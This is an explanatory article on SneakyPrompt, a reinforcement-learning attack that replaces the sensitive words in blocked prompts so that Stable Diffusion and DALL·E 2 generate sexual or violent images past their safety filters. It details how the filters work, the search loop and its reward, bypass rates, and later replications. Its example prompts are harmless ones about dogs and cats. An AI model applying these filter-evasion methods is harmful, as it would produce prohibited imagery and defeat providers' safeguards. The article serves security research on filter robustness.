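# SneakyPrompt: a reinforcement-learning attack on the safety filters of text-to-image models

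## Image generators, their safety filters and adversarial prompts

SneakyPrompt is an algorithm for getting blocked prompts past the safety filter of a text-to-image model, a program that generates an image from a written description. It replaces the offending words in a blocked prompt, sends the new prompt to the model and uses the response to choose the next replacement. The goal is an image that passes the filter and still shows what the original prompt described. Yuchen Yang, Bo Hui, Haolin Yuan and Yinzhi Cao of Johns Hopkins University and Neil Gong of Duke University posted the work in May 2023 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

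Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, tested the algorithm on Stable Diffusion, an openly released model, and on OpenAI's DALL·E 2. They used it to generate sexual or violent images, which the field calls "not safe for work" (NSFW). It got past every filter they tried, though not for every prompt. On DALL·E 2, whose filter outsiders could not inspect, it succeeded for 57% of prompts, while the earlier methods they compared succeeded for at most 1%. The team reported its findings to OpenAI, which did not respond, and to Stability AI, which helped create Stable Diffusion and expressed interest in working with the team on stronger filters. OpenAI removed DALL·E 2 from its developer interface on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, and now directs developers to its gpt-image-2.6 models.

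### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is the best example because its code is public. A tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 49,000. A common word such as "cat" is a single token, while a rare or invented word is split into several, so the tokeniser can process even gibberish. A text encoder then converts the tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that similar meanings lie close together. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with Diffusers* (2022) gives the embedding's size as 77 × 768, with 768 numbers for each of 77 token positions.

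The text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair at OpenAI on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step takes N images and their N captions, which allow N² pairings. The step adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and to lower that of the N² − N false ones. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v,

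$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After training, a photograph of a cat and the words "a photograph of a cat" have similar embeddings, so a computer can compare a picture with a sentence directly. Stable Diffusion's filter depends on this, and so does SneakyPrompt.

The image starts as noise. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines a 64 × 64 grid of random values. A neural network estimates the noise in the grid, removes part of it and repeats this about 50 times. A decoder then expands the cleaned grid into an image of 512 × 512 pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this use of a small compressed grid instead of pixels, which saves a lot of computation.

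The prompt steers each of those steps through an operation called cross-attention,

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Here Q comes from the unfinished picture, K and V come from the text embedding, and d is the length of the vectors. For each region of the picture, the formula weights each token by its relevance to that region and combines the tokens' contributions in those proportions. The network receives the prompt only as this embedding, so a string of tokens whose embedding lies near that of "cat" will tend to produce a cat, whatever the string looks like to a person.

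The software draws a new seed for every run unless the user fixes the seed, as Hugging Face's *Reproducibility* guide explains, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Xu, Zhang and Shi point out in *Secret Seeds in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the seed can also control noise used at intermediate steps. A filter that examines pictures may therefore block a prompt on one attempt and allow it on the next.

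### Three kinds of filter

Yang and colleagues found no existing classification of safety filters for image generators and drew up their own, according to what the filter examines:

- A text-based filter examines the prompt. It may search for words on a blocklist, measure whether the prompt's embedding lies close to that of a prohibited phrase, or run a classifier that sorts prompts into sensitive and non-sensitive.
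- An image-based filter examines the finished picture, for example with a classifier trained on labelled images.
- A text-image-based filter works with both, usually by comparing embeddings.

Stable Diffusion's original filter belongs to the text-image group. It came without documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its operation from the code:

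1. The model generates an image from the prompt.
2. CLIP's image encoder converts the image into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. The filter computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and 17 stored ones, each of which is the CLIP text embedding of an unsafe concept.
4. If any of the 17 similarities exceeds the threshold for its concept, the user receives a black image.

The thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22. Three more stored embeddings represent depictions of children. When an image is close to one of them, all 17 thresholds drop by 0.01, which makes the filter slightly stricter. The only text this text-image filter uses is its fixed list of concepts, not the user's prompt.

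The developers published the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model's public description, explained that hiding the concepts would make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Rando and colleagues still recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. They ran lists of common and offensive words through CLIP's text encoder, which took about a minute on a rented graphics card, and looked for matches. All 17 concepts concerned sexual content, so the filter did not screen for violence or gore.

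The filter also blocked harmless images. Boykis (2022) encountered this with a prompt about dolphins. When Rando and colleagues requested a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts that differed only in their seed. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or "a man". CLIP had apparently learned to associate Trump's likeness with the concept "nsfw", and the filter inherited that association.

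### Adversarial prompts

The formal definition needs little notation. Let M be the text-to-image model, p a prompt and M(p) the resulting image. Let F be the filter, with F(M, p) = 1 when it blocks the request and 0 when it lets it through. Yang and colleagues call the original, blocked prompt the target prompt, $p_t$. A prompt $p_a$ is adversarial relative to $p_t$, where $F(M, p_t) = 1$, if it meets two conditions:

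- $F(M, p_a) = 0$, so that the new prompt passes the filter;
- $M(p_a)$ has similar visual semantics to $M(p_t)$, so that the new image shows what the target prompt asked for.

The paper describes F = 0 as meaning that the image has no sensitive content. Taken literally, that would make the two conditions contradict each other, because the new image has to show the same sensitive content. The definition makes sense only if F is the filter's output, whether or not that output is correct.

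To give a harmless example, Yang and colleagues altered Stable Diffusion's filter to block cats and dogs, and placed it after DALL·E 2. Their target prompt was "I couldn't resist petting the adorable little cat". Replacing "cat" with "teapot" should get the request past the filter, but the picture would show a teapot instead of a cat. "Kitten" would preserve the meaning, but the filter should still block it. SneakyPrompt found the substitute "glucose", which led DALL·E 2 to draw a cat that the filter let through.

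The rest of the sentence probably helped the model generate the animal. In another example, "The maintenance wet nose nuzzled its owner's hand", the wet nose and the owner already suggest a dog. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues gave examples with made-up words and less context, such as "legrfy" for a dog lying on a sofa, which suggests that the replacement can carry some of the meaning itself. It is hard to tell how much, because neither set of examples includes a control that uses the same sentence with the animal left out.

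Such prompts can exist because the filter and the generator are separate systems that process the same request differently, so their results can disagree. The mismatch is widest for a blocklist, which compares strings of letters, while the generator works from an embedding. The word "glucose" can therefore pass a list of banned animal names even when it leads the generator to draw a cat. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, had already shown that invented words can evoke specific visual concepts, and warned that this might make blocklists ineffective. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the link between gibberish and image was. A filter that examines the picture is harder to evade because the cat is visible in it. But the filter still reduces the picture to a score and compares that with a threshold, and a recognisable cat can score too low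 to be blocked.

Yang and colleagues describe the attack geometrically. Prompts with similar meanings form a ball in the space of text embeddings, and the filter, whatever it examines, acts as a boundary in that space between blocked and permitted prompts. If the boundary cuts through a ball of prompts with a prohibited meaning, some of those prompts lie on the permitted side, and the attack searches for one. This description is exact only for text-based filters. When the filter examines images, the outcome also depends on the random seed, so a prompt near the boundary will pass some of the time.

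SneakyPrompt tests the idea by rescaling each filter's output to run from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 blocked. It then averages the outputs over 200 NSFW target prompts and the adversarial prompts found for them. It also measures the CLIP similarity between each adversarial prompt's image and the text of its target prompt. Images made from the target prompts with the filter off scored 0.298.

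| Filter | Similarity of adversarial image to target text | Output for target prompts | Output for adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword blocklist | 0.291 | 1 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion's original filter | 0.289 | 0.546 | 0.441 |
| Image classifier | 0.276 | 0.791 | 0.411 |
| Image classifier using CLIP embeddings | 0.271 | 0.885 | 0.473 |
| Text classifier | 0.267 | 0.976 | 0.482 |

Except with the blocklist, which gives only a yes-or-no result, the adversarial prompts score not far below 0.5. This is consistent with a search that stops soon after crossing a boundary. The similarity scores fall only a little, but the comparison includes no score for unrelated images, so it is hard to tell how much meaning is lost in a drop from 0.298 to 0.267.

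### What the attacker can do

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker with closed-box access. The attacker can send any prompt to the online model and receives either an image or a sign of refusal, such as a black picture, but cannot see the model's internal embeddings or how its filter works. Because providers often charge per request, the attacker's queries are also limited, to 60 per target prompt in the paper's main set-up.

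The attacker also runs a shadow text encoder, a stand-in for the encoder inside the attacked model, on a private computer, where queries are free and unlimited. For Stable Diffusion, the shadow encoder can be an exact copy, since the model uses a public version of CLIP. OpenAI did not release the version used in DALL·E 2, so the attacker has to use a related public version and hope that the two encoders place similar texts in similar positions.

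An ordinary paying customer with a decent graphics card would have all of this. The assumption that the provider never reacts may be generous to the attacker. A blocked prompt only uses up a query, whereas a real company could suspend an account after a run of refusals.

The paper considers two ways of using adversarial prompts. In a one-time attack, the attacker searches for a new prompt for each image. In a re-use attack, the attacker resubmits a prompt that has worked before, perhaps one that somebody else found. Re-use avoids a new search and, according to the first version of the paper, also lowers the risk of detection. However, a new seed produces a new image, which an image-based filter may block.

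### Earlier attacks

Before SneakyPrompt, people got past these filters largely by hand. Rando and colleagues described "prompt dilution", which adds details unrelated to the prohibited subject. The extra details move the picture's embedding away from that of any single unsafe concept, so its similarity can fall below the threshold even though the prohibited content is plainly visible. To counter this, they suggested checking parts of the picture separately and filtering the prompt as well. When Yang and colleagues reused prompts of this kind, 33% passed Stable Diffusion's filter (23.51% in the first version of their paper) and none passed DALL·E 2's.

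Earlier automated attacks on text aimed to fool classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "positive review" to a passage. TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), replaces important words with synonyms until the label changes. TextBugger swaps or substitutes characters within words, and BAE uses a language model to propose replacements. All three try to keep the text understandable to a human reader. An attack on an image generator must still produce the right picture, but its prompt can be nonsense to people.

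Synonyms work poorly for that. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) explains that image generators are very sensitive to individual words, and that a less common synonym often has a second meaning, which the model may draw instead. Replacing "cat" with "tom", for instance, could make the model draw a man. Yang and colleagues add that the classifier attacks need many queries and that the prompts they find often fail when reused.

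At the same time as Yang and colleagues, Maus and others searched for meaningless strings that make a generator draw a chosen kind of object. Their method was not designed to bypass filters, and when Yang and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion, it got no NSFW images past the filter in 5,000 queries.

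## How the search works

SneakyPrompt automates the trial and error people had been doing by hand. It scores each image that gets past the safety filter and uses the score to improve its next guess. The paper's final version, from November 2023, describes the method in the most detail.

### The loop

Yang and colleagues first choose which words to replace by comparing the target prompt with a public list of sensitive words. If nothing matches, they use a text classifier that estimates how likely the prompt is to be NSFW. To find which word to replace first, they delete each one in turn and pick the one whose removal lowers the estimate most.

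By default, three tokens take the place of each sensitive word, and the rest of the sentence stays as it was. In one of the paper's harmless examples, "gregory faced wright" replaced "cat". The search then runs as follows:

1. The shadow text encoder converts the target prompt into an embedding. This happens once, on the attacker's computer.
2. The search picks replacement tokens and inserts them into the prompt.
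3. It sends the new prompt to the image generator. A black picture, or no picture, counts as a block.
4. After a block, the search returns to step 2.
5. If an image arrives, a CLIP image encoder converts it into an embedding. The search computes the cosine similarity between this and the embedding from step 1, on a scale from 0 to 1.
6. If the similarity is at least 0.26, the search ends. Otherwise it returns to step 2, until it runs out of queries.

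If the search never reaches the 0.26 threshold, it outputs the highest-scoring prompt that passed the filter, if any did. A prompt can therefore count as having bypassed the filter even though its image scored below the threshold.

Yang and colleagues compare the new image with the target prompt's text. Comparing it with the image that the target prompt produces would be more natural, but the filter withholds that image, as they point out in the first version of the paper. The threshold of 0.26 is less lenient than it looks, because images made from the target prompts with the filter off averaged only 0.298.

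### Why blind search is costly

CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *CLIP* documentation, and two of those only mark the start and end of a text. SneakyPrompt considers only tokens of up to ten characters, which leaves 29,127. If three of them replace one word, the number of combinations is

$$29{,}127^3 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{13}.$$

Trying every combination at one query per second would take almost 800,000 years. A second sensitive word squares the number of combinations, to about 6 × 10²⁶. A stricter length limit of three characters per token leaves only 625 tokens, which form about 240 million combinations.

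The search is easier than these figures suggest, because many combinations work and the attacker needs only one. Against Stable Diffusion's original filter, random guessing took about 1,100 queries on average, which suggests that roughly one combination in a thousand worked. Random guessing still takes far more queries than the main method, which is limited to 60.

### Learning from each response

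Reinforcement learning adjusts a program by trial and error, using a numerical reward for each action. In SneakyPrompt, the program is a policy network, a small neural network that assigns a probability to every possible choice of replacement tokens. Each choice is an action, and its reward depends on the image generator's response.

The policy network picks the tokens one after another. If C = (c₁, c₂, c₃) is the choice for one sensitive word, its probability is

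$$P(C) = P(c_1)\,P(c_2 \mid c_1)\,P(c_3 \mid c_1, c_2).$$

The network chooses the three tokens one at a time. For each, it computes 29,127 probabilities and draws a token at random according to them, so it never has to list the probabilities of all 2.5 × 10¹³ three-token combinations. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries information about earlier tokens forward to later ones. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020), which shares an author, Yinzhi Cao, with *SneakyPrompt*, had used the same kind of network to place small patches on photographs so that image classifiers mislabelled them.

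The reward for query q, out of a maximum of Q, is

$$r_q = \begin{cases} \text{similarity of the image to the target prompt} & \text{if the prompt passes,} \\ -\,q/(10Q) & \text{if the filter blocks it.} \end{cases}$$

After each query, the algorithm changes the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\,r_q \ln P(C).$$

Since P(C) lies between 0 and 1, −ln P(C) is positive and shrinks as P(C) grows. Reducing the loss therefore makes the same choice more probable if the reward is positive and less probable if it is negative. The reward applies to all the tokens together because the generator returns one result for the whole prompt.

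This rule comes from a family of algorithms called REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. The aim is to raise the expected reward, the average of r(C) over all choices weighted by their probabilities. Its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest as the weights change, is

$$\nabla \sum_C P(C)\,r(C) = \sum_C P(C)\,r(C)\,\nabla \ln P(C),$$

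because ∇P = P ∇ln P. The right-hand side is an average over choices drawn from the network, so a single query gives an estimate of it that is correct on average. The attacker needs no access to the inside of the image generator or the filter, which is why the method suits a closed-box attack.

However, a single query gives a very noisy estimate. The network also starts from random weights for each target prompt, so it keeps nothing it learned from earlier prompts, and it gets at most 60 updates per prompt.

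The growing penalty also departs from Williams's theory, which assumes that the link between choices and rewards stays the same over time. SneakyPrompt penalises the same blocked prompt more heavily later in the search. Yang and colleagues intend this to discourage long searches, but the network can't control the query number, so the growing penalty mainly makes prompts blocked later change the network's weights more.

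The formula also lacks a baseline, which is a typical reward subtracted from each result so that only better-than-usual choices become more probable. *PatchAttack* and many similar algorithms use one. Without a baseline, the tokens behind any image that passes the filter become more probable, even if the image no longer shows the subject. Williams reported a general belief that algorithms work better with a baseline, but his own analysis did not settle the matter.

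### A worked example

This table shows an example search for the target prompt "The playful dog ran around the park, chasing after a frisbee", with a filter that blocks dogs and a maximum of 60 queries. The similarity scores and image descriptions are invented, and the table omits the queries between the ones shown, some of which pass the filter and some of which are blocked.

| Query | Filter | Similarity | Reward | Result |
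|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes | 0.17 | 0.17 | A park and a frisbee but no dog; the search goes on |
| 6 | Blocks | – | −0.01 | These tokens become slightly less probable |
| 14 | Passes | 0.24 | 0.24 | An indistinct dog; the best so far, but the search goes on |
| 30 | Blocks | – | −0.05 | These tokens become less probable |
| 31 | Passes | 0.27 | 0.27 | A clear dog; the score exceeds 0.26 and the search ends |

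The formula gives penalties of 6/(10 × 60) = 0.01 and 30/(10 × 60) = 0.05. Other things being equal, the size of each adjustment is proportional to the reward, so the pass at query 14 has 24 times the effect of the block at query 6. Even a block at the last query brings a penalty of only 0.1, so the network learns mostly from prompts that pass, and a run of early blocks changes it little.

The real search for this sentence was much shorter. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues report that the made-up word "shksje" successfully replaced "dog" on the first query, before the network had learned anything. Three other dog and cat prompts took two queries each, so the network could update only once between them, and learning can matter only for harder prompts and stricter filters.

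### Widening the search and stopping early

Sometimes replacing the obvious word is not enough, because other words in the prompt also trigger the filter or lead the generator to draw the prohibited subject. After five blocked attempts in a row, SneakyPrompt replaces one more word, the next in the classifier's ranking. This gives the search more freedom, but it also greatly increases the number of possible combinations and removes more of the original sentence.

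To limit the damage, the search stops once it is replacing 30% or more of the prompt. The frisbee prompt has eleven words, so the search could replace three (27%) but would stop at a fourth (36%). It also stops if the reward hardly changes over three consecutive queries, on the assumption that further queries would bring little improvement.

The paper's pseudocode contains what looks like a mistake in this last rule. It stops the search when

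$$|r_{q-2} + r_q - 2r_{q-1}| < 0.0001.$$

This expression is zero whenever the reward changes by equal steps, as it does over consecutive blocks. Taken literally, the rule would end the search after three blocks in a row, so the search could never reach the five it needs before it widens. The paper's prose describes a different rule, under which the three rewards themselves must be nearly equal. Successive penalties differ by about 0.0017, so a run of blocks would not end the search under that rule. The experiments presumably used the rule described in the prose.

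### Simpler searches

To find out whether reinforcement learning was worth the trouble, Yang and colleagues also built three simpler versions. They keep the rest of the loop and change only how step 2 picks the tokens:

- **Brute force** draws every token at random, each with the same probability.
- **Greedy search** draws the first token at random. It then tries every permitted token in second place and keeps the one that brings the text closest to the target prompt, according to the shadow text encoder. It fills the remaining places in the same way.
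- **Beam search** works on three lists of tokens at once. It extends each list with its three best next tokens, which gives nine lists, and keeps the three closest to the target prompt. At the end it uses the closest one.

Greedy search can miss a good combination because it never revisits a choice. A token that looks mediocre in the second position might have worked very well with the right third token. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several candidate lists, but it takes more computation. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues estimate that choosing m tokens from b candidates takes about bᵐ evaluations for brute force, b × m for greedy search and k × b × m for a beam search with k lists. For three tokens from 29,127 candidates and three lists, that comes to 2.5 × 10¹³, about 87,000 and about 262,000 evaluations, respectively. In the final version, the evaluations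 for greedy and beam search run on the attacker's computer and use no queries.

Greedy and beam search both ignore the filter when they pick tokens. They move towards the meaning of the target prompt, where a filter that examines meaning is most likely to block them. After a block, they start again from other random tokens. Greedy search is also limited to 29,127 different replacements for a given word, because the first token determines all the others. Brute force ignores both the meaning and the filter, but it can reach every combination.

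### Scoring candidates offline

Another variant keeps the policy network but does most of its learning without the image generator. It compares the text of each candidate with the text of the target prompt, using

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \|\hat{E}(p_a) - \hat{E}(p_t)\|,$$

where Ê is the shadow text encoder and the bars denote the distance between the two embeddings, again on a scale from 0 to 1. The network proposes candidates and learns from their scores until one reaches a set threshold. Only then does the attacker send a query. If the prompt passes, the search ends; if the filter blocks it, the network receives the usual penalty and the process starts again.

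This saves queries because unpromising candidates never reach the image generator. However, the search accepts the first prompt that passes and does not check the resulting image. It relies on the assumption that texts with similar embeddings produce similar images, so its images match the target less well. The main method can correct for a text whose embedding is close to the target's but whose image is different.

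### The geometric explanation

Yang and colleagues picture prompts with similar meanings as a ball that the filter's boundary cuts through. This assumes that the filter doesn't block the entire ball. If it did, as a defender would like, no prompt inside the ball would work. The picture also assumes that some of the permitted points inside the ball correspond to actual strings of tokens, because the attacker can reach only those points.

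In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues argue that a filter that examines images can also be mapped into the space of text embeddings. Each prompt leads to an image, and the prompt counts as blocked or permitted depending on what the filter does with that image. The result also depends on the random seed, so the boundary between blocked and permitted prompts is blurred.

A blocklist fits the picture poorly for a different reason. It compares spellings, so permitted points may be scattered among the blocked ones, with no smooth boundary between them.

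The idea that adversarial prompts lie within a ball around the target prompt is the least certain part. The main method compares the new image with the target text and never measures the distance between the two prompts, so it would accept a prompt from far outside the ball if the image matched. Greedy search, beam search and the offline variant do look for text close to the target prompt. The paper offers filter scores as support, but these show only that the prompts crossed from blocked to permitted, not where they lie in embedding space. Measuring the distances between target and adversarial prompts would test the idea more directly.

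## What the attack experiments measured

Yang and colleagues tested the attack with two sets of prompts written by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5): 200 descriptions of prohibited scenes and 100 harmless sentences about dogs and cats. The harmless set let them demonstrate the attack without showing offensive pictures. Their main target was Stable Diffusion 1.4, which they combined in turn with five filters against prohibited content and one against dogs and cats. They also attacked DALL·E 2 through OpenAI's paid interface, with whatever filter OpenAI had in place.

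### Bypass rates and queries

The second column of this table gives the share of target prompts that each filter blocked before any rewriting.

| Filter | Target prompts blocked | One-time bypass rate | Average queries | Re-use bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword blocklist | 100% | 100% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion's original filter | 63% | 100% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| Image classifier | 75% | 100% | 17.18 | 71.52% |
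| Image classifier using CLIP embeddings | 82% | 100% | 22.28 | 69.71% |
| Dog and cat image classifier | 81% | 99.43% | 17.25 | 59.25% |
| Text classifier | 94% | 78.84% | 19.65 | 100% |
| DALL·E 2's own filter | 100% | 57.15% | 24.49 | 100% |

The one-time bypass rate averaged 96.37% across the six filters on Stable Diffusion, with 14.68 queries per prompt. Some of the rates don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts (57.15% of 200 is 114.3), so they are probably averages over several runs.

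The re-use rates cover only prompts that had already worked once, so the 100% for DALL·E 2 means that all of those prompts passed again. It does not mean that every target prompt had a working substitute. Random seeds explain most of the differences between the rates, because re-using a prompt with a new seed gives a text-based filter the same words but an image-based filter a different image.

By that reasoning, DALL·E 2's filter mainly examined the prompt. But a filter that examined images would also have let the re-used prompts through if they often produced harmless pictures.

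Two of the text-based tests gave the attacker an advantage that a real attacker might not have. SneakyPrompt picks the words to replace using the same word list and text classifier that served as filters in these tests. Against the blocklist, the attack starts by removing the words that the filter blocks, so an average of only 2.26 queries is to be expected. The text classifier was still the hardest of the six filters to get past, even though the attacker could use a copy of it to rank the words.

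### Learning or stopping early?

Against Stable Diffusion's original filter, the main method needed far fewer queries than the alternatives:

| Method | One-time bypass rate | Average queries | Re-use bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt with reinforcement learning | 100% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| TextFooler | 99.20% | 27.56 | 29.01% |
| TextBugger | 100% | 41.45 | 38.65% |
| BAE | 93.57% | 43.31 | 26.85% |
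| Greedy search | 78.21% | 189.38 | 37.14% |
| Beam search | 87.42% | 405.26 | 46.31% |
| Brute force | 100% | 1,094.05 | 61.35% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the low number of queries to both reinforcement learning and early stopping, but they ran no experiment to separate the two. The main method could make at most 60 queries and could stop earlier and return its best prompt so far, while the simpler searches could make up to 5,000. This difference in limits favors the main method when average query counts are compared, regardless of what its network learns.

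There is also reason to doubt that learning explains the whole gap. The policy network updates fewer than ten times in an average search, which is very little feedback for finding a working combination when only about one in a thousand random combinations works.

The main method's images, however, had an average similarity of 0.289 to the target text, above the threshold of 0.26, so the method was not simply accepting worse pictures. Its prompts also worked more often when reused than those from brute force. A fair test would run brute force under the same stopping rules, or run the main method with its network frozen. Without such a test, the results show that the method as a whole is efficient, but not how much of that efficiency comes from reinforcement learning.

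The variant of SneakyPrompt that scores candidates offline needed only 2.18 queries and had a one-time bypass rate of 96.42%, but its re-use rate fell to 55.25% and its images matched the target set less well. Giving the attacker an exact copy of Stable Diffusion's text encoder improved the images slightly and barely changed the number of queries (9.60 instead of 9.51). Because the exact copy helped so little, the attack is more plausible against products whose encoder is secret. Raising the similarity threshold lowered the re-use rate, probably because pictures closer to the prohibited subject are easier for a filter to recognise.

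### Did the pictures keep their meaning?

A bypass rate counts only prompts that pass the filter. To check whether the images still showed the prohibited subject, Yang and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists in the two sets:

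$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

Lower scores mean the sets are more alike. The paper gives two reference points, both measured against more than 40,000 real prohibited images. Pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the target prompts with its filter off scored 113, and pictures of dogs and cats scored 299.

| Filter | FID to real prohibited images, one-time | FID to real prohibited images, re-use |
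|---|---|---|
| Keyword blocklist | 129 | 158 |
| Stable Diffusion's original filter | 132 | 169 |
| Image classifier | 158 | 178 |
| Image classifier using CLIP embeddings | 161 | 185 |
| Text classifier | 184 | 182 |
| DALL·E 2's own filter | 187 | 243 |

The one-time images stayed close to the on-target reference for the blocklist and the original filter, but not for DALL·E 2. On re-use, the DALL·E 2 images scored 243, about 70% of the way from the on-target reference to the dogs and cats. One likely reason is that the search in a one-time attack keeps the best picture it has found, while in a re-use attack the attacker gets whatever the new seed produces.

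These FID scores may look worse than they should. FID tends to come out too high for small sets of images, and only about 114 of the 200 prompts got past DALL·E 2's filter. It is also affected by style, not just subject, and the on-target reference images came from Stable Diffusion, not DALL·E 2.

More importantly, FID describes a whole set of images, so it doesn't measure how many contained prohibited content. A score of 243 could come from a mixture of successes and failures, or from images that all drifted somewhat from the intended subject. The paper gives no count of images that both passed the filter and showed the intended subject, although its definition of an adversarial prompt requires both. The 57% for DALL·E 2 is therefore an upper limit on the rate of full success.

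### What the filters blocked to begin with

Stable Diffusion's original filter blocked only 63% of the target prompts, so 37% passed without any attack. This matters most for interpreting the re-use rate of 69.35%. If the team attacked all 200 prompts, the attack roughly doubled the 37% pass rate. If they attacked only the blocked prompts, the baseline would be lower but still above zero, because a blocked prompt may pass with another seed. Resubmitting the unaltered target prompts with new seeds would have measured this baseline.

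The paper also claims that filters with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are more robust. The main evidence is that the text classifier, which has about 67 million parameters, had the lowest one-time bypass rate on Stable Diffusion. But its re-use rate was 100%, the same as for the blocklist, which has no parameters.

The two image classifiers for prohibited content don't fit the claim either. The one using CLIP embeddings has about 216,000 parameters and the other about 2.3 million. Both had a one-time bypass rate of 100%, but the smaller one took more queries to bypass (22.28 versus 17.18) and had a slightly lower re-use rate.

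The parameter counts are misleading. The paper lists the original filter as having no parameters, although it can't work without CLIP's image encoder, which has about 300 million. Counting the encoder would make the original filter larger than the text classifier, yet the attack got past it in fewer than ten queries on average. The experiment can't isolate the effect of size because it tested so few filters, and they also differ in their training data and in what they examine.

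The conference's reviewers were concerned that DALL·E 2 was the only closed-box product in the study. Yang and colleagues agreed that more tests would have strengthened the paper but replied that many other products had no well-documented programming interface or charged too much.

### Later tests of SneakyPrompt

Researchers have since used SneakyPrompt as a baseline for their own attacks, often on newer models. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compared it with JailFuzzer, and *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with PromptTune. Three of PromptTune's five developers, Yuchen Yang, Yinzhi Cao and Neil Gong, also worked on SneakyPrompt. *JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) also included comparisons with SneakyPrompt.

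The table shows SneakyPrompt's results in the three studies that reported figures for its success. The results vary widely, largely because the studies count different things.

| Study | Image generator | Filters | What counts as success | SneakyPrompt's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | SDXL-Turbo | Keyword blocklist | The prompt passes | 100% |
| Jiang and colleagues | SDXL-Turbo | Text classifier | The prompt passes | 46–88% |
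| Jiang and colleagues | SDXL-Turbo | Image classifier using CLIP embeddings | The image passes | 97–100% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | A text filter and an image filter | At least one of eight images passes and a separate detector flags it as NSFW | 11.24% |
| Zheng and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | OpenAI's own | The same | 0.72% |
| Li and colleagues | Three versions of Stable Diffusion | One of two text filters | The prompt passes and a detector flags at least one of four images as unsafe | 5–21% |

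The PromptTune study comes closest to a replication, because it reuses three of the original filters. It supports the original results for the blocklist and the image classifier. Against the text classifier, SneakyPrompt got 88% of short prompts through, but only 46% and 51% in two sets of prompts about four times as long. Longer prompts may contain more words that trigger the classifier, and SneakyPrompt can replace only a limited share of them.

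Jiang and colleagues also submitted the prompts unaltered, a comparison missing from the original paper. Between 9% and 53% passed, depending on the filter and the set of prompts. The 53% was for the image classifier on one set, so the attack accounts for only part of SneakyPrompt's 100% pass rate there.

The *JANUS* results are much lower. Zheng and colleagues used 200 human-written prompts and counted an attack as successful only if the image was explicit. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, only 34% of SneakyPrompt's prompts passed the text filter, and many of those failed at the next stage. On DALL·E 3, 8.21% passed the text filter, and the overall success rate was 0.72%, or one or two prompts out of 200.

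Small differences in this study mean little because its reported figures are inconsistent. The overall rate should be the product of the rates for the two stages, but 34% of 31% is 10.5%, and the study reports 11.24%. The main comparison gives JANUS a success rate of 3.39% on DALL·E 3, while a later test of its components gives 1.39%.

By contrast, Dong and colleagues report that JailFuzzer succeeded for about 80% of prompts on the same product, DALL·E 3. They counted an image as a success if it passed the filter and had a CLIP similarity to the target prompt of more than 0.26. But the images had an FID of 305 to 309 from real prohibited images, worse than the reference of 299 for dogs and cats. Dong and colleagues attribute this to DALL·E 3's distinctive style. That may be part of the explanation, but CLIP similarity is also a coarse test. As Zheng and colleagues point out, a picture of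 a clothed person can score highly against a description of a naked one.

Dong and colleagues used the original 200 prohibited prompts to test attacks on Stable Diffusion. Their charts show that SneakyPrompt had high bypass rates but used more queries than JailFuzzer against most filters.

*Mind the Gap* measured how well SneakyPrompt's prompts transfer to other filters, not how well the attack works when it can learn from its target. Li and colleagues wanted to compare attacks that never query their target, so they let SneakyPrompt search against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its original filter and then tried the finished prompts elsewhere. About 33% passed each of the two new text filters. Li and colleagues note that SneakyPrompt had an advantage whenever the target also used Stable Diffusion 1.5. That advantage was limited to the image generator, because the search received no feedback from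 the filters under test and had trained against a filter that examines images, not text.

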